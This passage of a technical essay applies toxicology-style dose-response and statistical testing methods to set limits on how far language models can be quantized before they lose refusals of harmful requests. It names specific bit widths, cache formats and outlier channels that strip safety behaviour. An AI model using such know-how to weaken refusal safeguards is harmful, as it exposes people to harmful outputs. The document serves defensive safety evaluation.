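Xu and colleagues did not fit a sensitivity distribution, but their results allow a rough one. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding step, so a lognormal curve for the step is close to a normal curve for the number of bits. The AdvBench column has a mean of 3.0 bits and a standard deviation of 1.26. The most fragile 5% of models would then begin to fail at or above:

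3.0 + 1.645 × 1.26 ≈ 5.1 bits

A developer who rounded this up would set a limit of 6 bits, but Qwen-2.5-7B had already lost about a third of its refusals at that level.

The estimate is also slightly too low because it uses the first level each model failed. Each model reaches 10% somewhere between that level and the last one it passed. Charles, Wu and Ducrot (2021), in *How to account for the uncertainty from standard toxicity tests*, enter such values into a sensitivity distribution as intervals instead of single numbers. Doing so here raises the estimate to about 5.8 bits. Using the first failing levels from HarmBench instead gives 6.8 bits.

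Eleven models are too few to describe the most fragile 5%. Even if they were a random sample, the chance that none of them came from that 5% would be 0.95¹¹, or 57%. A tester would need 59 models for a 95% chance of including at least one. *The applicability of species sensitivity distributions to the development of generic doses*, which concerns radiation treatment for insect pests, describes even 15 species as only marginally sufficient.

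A single model also has a large effect on the result. Without Qwen-2.5-7B, the AdvBench estimate would fall from 5.1 to 4.1 bits, which rounds up to a limit of 5 bits. At 5 bits, Qwen complied with 37 of the 48 prompts it had originally refused. As with aniline, the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include a sensitive member.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the AdvBench estimate is 6.6 bits after allowing for the small sample. The eleven models come from only seven developers, and if they are only as informative as seven independent models, the bound rises to 7.3 bits. Sharing a developer may matter less than this adjustment implies, since models from the same developer differed by 1.8 bits on average, compared with 1.3 for all pairs. But there are only five same-developer pairs, and the models in each pair usually differ in size.

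No statistical correction can fix how the sample was chosen. Xu and colleagues picked well-known models that anyone can download, the newest from early 2025. A distribution fitted to them gives little information about models with newer designs or training methods, just as a sample of fish gives little information about insects.

### Does dividing by ten mean anything?

A tenfold safety margin makes sense for the rounding step but not for the bit count. Dividing the rounding step by ten adds about 3.3 bits, as noted earlier. Dividing a 4-bit limit by ten would give 0.4 bits, which is less safe, and multiplying it by ten would give 40 bits, more than the original model uses. But toxicologists chose the factor of 10 for animals and people, so the right margin for language models has to be based on data from language models.

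Suppose a developer tests one of the eleven models in the table, sets the limit one bit above its first failing level, and then uses that limit for another of the eleven. The next table gives a first estimate of how often the second model would fail at that limit, based on all 110 ordered pairs of models.

| Extra bits added as a margin | Second model fails, AdvBench | Second model fails, HarmBench |
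|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 41% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% |

A limit found on one model and applied to another without a margin fails more than a third of the time. Adding a margin of 3 or 4 bits cuts the failure rate to between 0% and 10%, so a factor of ten in the rounding step is about the right size. This agreement is a coincidence, and it is fragile because Qwen-2.5-7B accounts for every AdvBench failure at margins of 2 or more bits. One more model like it would change the last rows considerably.

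The margin also reduces the memory saved by about a third, because it raises a limit of 4 bits to 7 or 8. It makes sense as a temporary rule for an untested model, since a developer can drop it after testing the model.

The margin also does not cover a change of quantizer. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Of the requests it had originally refused, the model complied with 7.1% under one format and 30.3% under the other, compared with 0.2% for the evenly spaced 8-bit values in their simulations. The 30.3% format uses only two bits for the digits of each number and most of the rest for its scale. A limit of "8 bits" based on the simulations would have allowed this format.

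### Why some models fail earlier

*Defence mechanisms* criticises sensitivity distributions because they show that species differ but not why. If developers knew why models differ, they might be able to adjust a limit for a particular model, as toxicologists do when they know how a chemical behaves in people.

Xu and colleagues trace the differences to a few extreme values. For each word or part of a word, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. Each position in a list is called a channel. In many models, a few channels have a much wider range than the rest, and a simple quantizer uses one rounding step for all of them. At b bits, that step is the range of the widest channel divided by 2ᵇ − 1. Suppose the widest channel runs from −30 to 30, while a channel that helps trigger refusal runs from −1 to 1. At 4 bits the step is 60/15, or 4, so every value in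 the narrower channel rounds to zero. At 8 bits the step is 0.24, and the narrower channel keeps about nine distinct values. If that channel had its own rounding step, the step would be only 0.13 at 4 bits.

This could also explain why perplexity misses the damage. Perplexity reflects everything the model represents, while refusal may depend on a few weak signals that the same rounding error can swamp. Xu and colleagues describe these signals as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the model's signals in general. But they derived that figure by assuming that refusal signals are 100 to 1,000 times weaker than average, without measuring their strength directly.

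The single-layer experiments are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues quantized only the first layer's cache in Qwen-2.5-7B to 3 bits and ran AdvBench.

| Channels quantized in the first layer | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|
| All, with one shared scale | 82.9% |
| All, each with its own scale | 21.4% |
| All except the most extreme 5% | 75.1% |
| Only the most extreme 5% | 16.1% |
| A random 5% | 0.0% |

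Most of the damage comes from rounding the ordinary channels, and giving each channel its own scale prevents much of it. In this model, quantizing every layer's keys to 4 bits caused 475 new failures, while quantizing the values caused 3.

### A diagnostic for each model

Xu and colleagues turned this explanation into a diagnostic. A tester first quantizes one layer at a time to find the layer where quantization destroys the most refusals, and counts how many other layers are sensitive. At the most sensitive layer, the tester then compares one shared scale with separate scales and calculates the per-channel reduction (PCR):

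PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with one shared scale)

Qwen-2.5-7B lost 68.8% of its refusals with a shared scale and 31.2% with separate scales on the 63-prompt set, so its PCR is about 55%. Gemma-2-9B lost 5.4% with a shared scale and none with separate scales, so its PCR is 100%.

A high PCR suggests that extreme channels are degrading the refusal signals, and the recommended remedy is to give each group of 64 channels its own scale. A low PCR suggests that the extreme channels themselves carry refusal. In that case, finer scales don't help much, and the tester should keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. Models with an intermediate PCR or many sensitive layers may need both remedies. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

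The remedies often worked well. Keeping Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers at 16 bits cut its lost refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and increased cache memory by 7%. The diagnostic also led to the right remedy for OLMo-2-7B, whose developer made none of the original eleven models. Using separate scales for small groups cut its lost refusals on 200 AdvBench requests from 58.0% to zero.

The PCR itself is less reliable. Xu and colleagues recommend small groups alone when the PCR is above 70% and few layers are sensitive. Qwen-2.5-7B's PCR was below 70% on the 63-prompt set, but it was 74% in the AdvBench results in the table above, where only two layers were sensitive. By that rule, the AdvBench results would have favored small groups alone, which would have been the wrong choice because they cut the model's losses at 4 bits only from 90.3% to 88.2%. For Mistral-7B, random sets of 20 prompts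 gave PCRs from 0% to 100%.

The PCR also does not show how much a remedy will help. KIVI, a published quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%. DeepSeek-7B has the next-highest PCR of the eight models tested with KIVI, but its losses fell only from 85.3% to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the PCR predicts the direction of the improvement better than its size.

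### Can the mechanism adjust a limit?

To adjust a limit for a new model, a developer needs to know the bit count at which that model will fail, and the PCR predicts this poorly. Across the eleven models, its correlation with the first failing level on AdvBench is −0.47, which could be due to chance, and it weakens to −0.25 when Qwen-2.5-7B is excluded.

The share of refusals lost at the most sensitive layer does better, with a correlation of 0.69. Qwen-2.5-72B is an exception. It lost 51.9% of its refusals in the diagnostic, when one layer was quantized to 3 bits, but only 1.2% on AdvBench when the whole cache was quantized to 3 bits. The diagnostic uses a cruder quantizer than the main tests, so a model can look fragile in the diagnostic but robust in the main tests.

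For a chemical, measuring how fast it clears from human blood is far safer than finding the dose that causes harm. The diagnostic has no similar advantage over direct testing, because it also requires a tester to quantize the new model and count lost refusals. Scanning 32 layers with 63 prompts takes 2,016 answers, almost as many as the 2,080 needed to run all of AdvBench at four different bit widths, and the AdvBench test measures the loss of refusals directly.

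The mechanism is more useful for deciding when not to borrow a limit. A developer can check for extreme channels by running the model on ordinary text, with no harmful prompts. If a new model has channels as extreme as those in Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer, developers should not apply a limit found on Gemma-2-9B until somebody has tested it on the new model. The absence of extreme channels would be weaker evidence that the limit can be borrowed, because nobody has shown that every fragile model has them.

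## Would other tests support a better limit?

A developer who has to test each new model directly may not need a dose-response curve. The developer can instead use non-inferiority tests or a family of methods called distribution-free risk control to approve or reject individual builds. Another option is to drop general limits and compare every build with its original model.

An invented example shows how these options differ. A developer has 8-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit builds of one model and will accept a drop of up to 5 percentage points in the model's refusal rate. The original model refuses 360 of 400 harmful prompts.

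| Build | New failures | New refusals | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4 | 4 | 0 points |
| 5-bit | 12 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit | 24 | 12 | 3.0 |

All three observed losses are below 5 points, but the true losses could be larger.

### Requiring evidence that the loss is small

A "no significant loss" rule approves a build unless the data show harm. A non-inferiority test approves it only if the data rule out too much harm. If L is the true fall in the refusal rate and m is the margin (the largest fall the developer will tolerate), the hypotheses are:

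H₀: L ≥ m

H₁: L < m

The build passes if the data reject H₀. At the usual 5% level, this means that the one-sided 95% upper limit on L must be below m. For b new failures and c new refusals among n prompts, that limit is approximately:

[b − c + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)] / n

The upper limits are 1.2 points for the 8-bit build, 3.6 for the 5-bit build and 5.5 for the 4-bit build. The 8-bit and 5-bit builds pass, but the 4-bit build fails even though its observed loss is only 3 points.

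An equivalence test rules out a rise in refusals larger than m as well as a drop larger than m. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, and a build passes if its 90% interval lies between −m and +m. A non-inferiority test suits lost refusals better, because a tester can limit refusals of harmless requests separately.

The next table shows the most compressed build that each rule would allow if the number of prompts changed but the percentages did not.

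| Prompts | No significant loss | Non-inferiority | Benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit |
| 400 | 4-bit | 5-bit | 5-bit |
| 1,600 | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |

A developer who wants to release the 4-bit build is better off running a small test under the first rule, but needs a large one under non-inferiority. With 1,600 prompts, the build's loss is statistically significant, but the test also shows that the loss is below 5 points.

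The benchmark dose column assumes that the loss rises in proportion to the size of the rounding step. The BMDL is 4.5 bits with 100 prompts, 4.1 with 400 and 3.8 with 1,600. With 100 prompts, a 5-bit build passes under the benchmark dose method but fails the non-inferiority test, because the benchmark dose curve combines the results from all three builds. That pass may be wrong if the loss doesn't rise proportionally.

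Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such tests. Adapted to a build with a true loss of L, it is:

n ≈ 6.18 × (share of prompts that flip) / (m − L)²

If the true losses equal the observed ones, the 5-bit build needs about 270 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, and the 4-bit build needs about 1,400. Singh also uses the formula for equivalence tests, but the resulting sample sizes give only about a 60% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. An 80% chance would take nearly 40% more prompts than Singh's tables list.

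Most published tests of compressed models show neither that the model is equivalent to the original nor that it differs significantly. Singh collected 1,398 accuracy comparisons between original models and older, community-made compressed builds. At a margin of 2 points, 4.9% of the comparisons showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and about 69% showed neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer builds from one company, 17.2% showed equivalence, 6.1% showed a significant difference, and about 78% showed neither.

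### Risk control without a curve

Distribution-free risk control offers a similar guarantee without assuming a particular dose-response curve or distribution of results. The best-known version is *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). To apply it here, the tester chooses a maximum risk α and a tolerated chance δ of approving a build whose risk is higher. The null hypothesis for each build is that its true risk is above α.

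Suppose the risk is the share of prompts that become new failures, with α and δ both at 5%. New refusals no longer offset new failures, so this is stricter than a limit on net loss. For yes-or-no results, the p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true risk were exactly 5%:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

A build with a 5% risk would average 20 failures in 400 prompts. The p-value is about 0.00001 for the 8-bit build's 4 failures, 0.036 for the 5-bit build's 12 and 0.85 for the 4-bit build's 24. For graded scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more conservative p-value, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. This p-value would be 0.097 for the 5-bit build, too high to approve it.

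The tester must also correct for testing three builds, because each test adds a chance of approving an unsafe one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2021 tutorial, gives the chance of at least one false approval when every setting is unsafe and the tests are independent. For three tests at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. A build then needs a p-value below 0.017 to pass, and only the 8-bit build has one.

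Fixed-sequence testing wastes less of the data. The tester sets the order in advance, usually from least to most compressed, tests each build at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Under this procedure, the 8-bit and 5-bit builds pass and the 4-bit build fails. No further correction is needed because a false approval can happen only if the first unsafe build in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance. The same procedure works for a series of non-inferiority tests.

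The guarantee holds even if risk falls and then rises again as compression increases, because each approved build has passed its own test. But the tester may stop too early and miss a safe build later in the sequence. Approving the 8-bit and 5-bit builds also doesn't guarantee anything about an untested 6-bit build.

Counting new failures instead of net loss can change the verdict on real data. With an 8-bit KV cache, Mixtral-8x7B had 12 new failures and 8 new refusals on the 320 HarmBench requests that Xu and colleagues used. The upper limit on its net loss is 3.5 points, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. Risk control would reject it, since a build with a 5% risk would quite often produce 12 or fewer new failures in 320 requests.

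### What happened when researchers used it

In *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) applied Learn then Test to a method that deletes entries from the KV cache instead of rounding them. They counted a request as a failure if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was more than 0.10 lower than with the full cache. They allowed failures on up to 5% of requests and tested 13 settings in order, from keeping 80% of the cache to keeping 20%.

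A setting could fail on at most 47 of 1,200 requests, or 3.9%, and still pass. For Llama-3.1-8B and a deletion method called SnapKV, the procedure approved keeping 75% of the cache on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents. On RULER-32K, another long-text test, even keeping 80% failed, so the procedure returned the full cache. On LongBench, choosing the smallest cache with an observed failure rate of 5% or less would have kept 5 to 10 percentage points less of the cache, but without the guarantee.

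The correction for multiple tests is a serious obstacle with thousands of settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, an older model that classifies text. The researchers could skip parts of the model, drop words from the input or stop the calculation early, which gave 6,480 combinations. With δ at 10%, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.000015.

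Pareto Testing uses half of the data to find and rank the combinations of settings for which no alternative both uses less compute and is more accurate. It then applies fixed-sequence testing to the other half. For tolerated accuracy losses from 2.5% to 20%, it found settings that used less compute than those found by other methods that offer a guarantee. Choosing the setting that used the least compute while meeting the limit on the observed data broke the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time. Pareto Testing can also control several risks at once. In one experiment, the researchers limited both the average loss and the loss in the worst-affected category. A developer could do the same with languages or topics as the categories.

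In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) looked for the smallest quantized copy of Llama-3.1-8B that lost no more than 10% on trivia questions, with 90% reliability. Selecting by average results alone led to copies that exceeded the limit, and the excess grew when a weaker judge model scored the answers. Their method scores many answers with a judge model, then corrects the average using the gap between judge and human labels on a smaller sample. A tester could use this to correct a biased refusal detector, as long as people label answers from every build.

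None of these studies measured refusal of harmful requests. They show that the procedure works on compressed models, but not how much compression it would allow under a safety limit.

### Do the test prompts resemble real use?

The guarantees apply only to prompts like those in the test. In the study by Kang and colleagues, they cover an equal mixture of 12 tasks, not each task separately or some other mixture. *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression* (2026) similarly distinguishes the population used for its own bounds from the requests a running system receives.

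Suppose a build newly fails on 1% of plain harmful requests and 20% of jailbreaks. If a tenth of the test prompts are jailbreaks, the overall risk in the test is 2.9%, but the risk in real use is 10.5% if half of users' harmful requests are jailbreaks. A larger test with the same mixture would only estimate the 2.9% more precisely.

This assumption is harder to defend for refusal than for trivia questions, because people who want harmful answers look for prompts that work and share them. Non-inferiority tests and benchmark doses have the same weakness. A developer can reduce it by setting separate limits for plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak, and by retesting when new attacks appear.

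### Testing every build, with no general limit

Kaya concluded that each build needs its own comparison with the original, because neither bit count nor perplexity predicted which builds would shift. Pooling different models can also hide a shift. Across Kaya's three 4-bit builds in the forced test, 138 prompts flipped towards harm and 112 flipped away from it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.11), even though the build of Qwen2.5-3B had clearly become more harmful.

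Kaya's study also shows how demanding such a policy can be. With a margin of ±5 points, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B passed the equivalence test on the judge's labels, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. It would fail on the human labels, which covered fewer answers and gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. A developer therefore has to decide before testing which labels to use.

Any exemption for 8-bit builds should name the exact format and not just the number of bits. Abbas and colleagues found that 8-bit compression did not significantly change how often any of their eight models refused harmless requests, and the largest change was 3.6 points. But Xu and colleagues found an 8-bit cache format that eliminated 30.3% of one model's refusals.

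Testing every build is the safest policy for anyone who can afford it, and a few hundred prompts may be enough for a mildly compressed build. A curve is still useful for three purposes:

- **Interpolation.** In the example, the line through the three builds predicts a loss of 0.8 points at 6 bits. A developer could use that estimate until somebody tests a 6-bit build.
- **Comparison of methods.** The bit count at which each method loses 5 points is more informative than one result at 4 bits. But the comparison needs several builds of each method. When Singh changed only the sample of calibration text, the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ on accuracy reversed in five of eight combinations of model and test.
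- **Planning.** The line predicts a loss of 7.2 points at 3 bits, so the developer would do better to spend the remaining prompts on the 4-bit build than on a new 3-bit one.

A sensible division of labour is to use the curve to choose which builds to test and a non-inferiority test to approve them.

### Who should choose the tolerated loss?

The 5-point margin, like a benchmark response, is a judgement to make before seeing the results.

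Toxicologists have tried to separate such choices from the science. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that distinguished risk assessment (how much harm, and how certain) from risk management (what to do about it). Without that separation, assessors may shape the science to suit a policy, or officials may present a policy choice as a scientific finding. For compression, the tester would estimate the loss at each compression level, and somebody else would decide how much loss to accept.

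Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable. The decision involves weighing harms against benefits, considering the cost of safety measures and allowing for uncertainty. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform but not determine their decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

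A fall in refusals does not directly measure harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, the harm per success and an exposure factor. The exposure factor is 1 for a model available through a public online service and can be higher for downloadable weights.

In principle, a developer could work backwards from this formula to set a limit. If people are expected to make 10,000 harmful requests of a certain kind each year, and a regulator will accept at most 100 extra harmful answers, the tolerated loss is 1 point. If downloadable weights doubled the exposure, the tolerated loss would be half a point. But Anterola and colleagues describe their cyberattack figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. The calculation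 can therefore show that 5 points is too lenient for some requests, but it can't yet be used to set an exact replacement.

They also argue for common minimum thresholds, so that companies do not compete by weakening their own. A shared margin for compression would have the same advantage, and a developer could still choose a stricter one.

### What should a developer publish?

Singh audited 16 claims, from research papers, model documentation and software companies' websites, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a margin stated in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks behind it. Of the 11 claims Singh could assess numerically, only one was based on too few questions to support a 2-point margin under the planning formula. Incomplete reporting was therefore a bigger problem than small tests.

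Singh proposes that developers declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report churn beside the net change, state the required sample size and release the result for every question. A safety limit needs some further details. The documentation could state:

- the exact original model, quantization software, version and settings;
- the harmful and harmless prompts, the decoding settings and the method of labelling answers;
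- the tolerated loss, who chose it and when;
- the new failures, new refusals and upper limit on the loss for every build tested, including those that failed;
- which changes would make the limit invalid, such as further training or a quantized KV cache.

In the example, the documentation would report that the 5-bit build lost 2.0 points, with an upper limit of 3.6. It would describe the 4-bit build as "not shown to be within 5 points", because the test did not show that its loss was more than 5 points either. Publishing full answers to harmful prompts could be dangerous, but releasing prompt identifiers and labels, as Kaya does, lets other people check the statistics.

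A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce its compression limit, but once it publishes the weights, users choose how much to compress. The developer can still influence that choice by publishing tested builds in popular formats, so that fewer people need to make their own.

As Kaya notes, someone who holds the weights can also remove the safety training directly. A published limit therefore does little to stop determined misuse. It mainly helps people who want a safe model but cannot test one, such as a small company building a service for customers.

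### When repair changes the curve

A developer whose compressed model fails can try to repair it instead of using more bits. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then trained the quantized model to prefer the original's answers. Their method, Q-resafe, updates only the weights that matter most for safety, about 60% of them by default. Before quantization, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time. The table shows the rates afterward.

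| Bits | Q-resafe | AWQ | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 10.5% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

If the developer tolerated a rise of 5 points in harmful answers, every compression method without repair would fail even at 8 bits. Judging by the observed rates alone, the repaired builds would pass at 8 and 4 bits and fail at 3. Repair shifts the whole curve, so a limit calculated for unrepaired builds would be far too strict for repaired ones. Using the repaired limit for unrepaired builds would be dangerous. The main experiments measured general usefulness but not refusals of harmless requests, so a tester should check those refusals before adopting the new limit.

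Developers can also protect safety during quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the model before rounding. It keeps the model's predictions close to those of the aligned model and pushes them away from those of the version without alignment training where the two versions differ most. On a multiple-choice safety test, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6%. With weights and activations at 4 bits, it scored 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one. If the limit allowed a drop of 5 points, only the new method would pass, although the existing method had slightly better perplexity.

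Repair can also make it unclear which model is the original. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 8-bit quantization to restore safety to models that had lost it through further training. When a fifth of the further-training examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time before the repair and 11.0% after it. The repaired 8-bit build would pass any non-inferiority test against its 16-bit source despite these remaining harmful answers, so the developer should compare it with the aligned model that existed before the further training.
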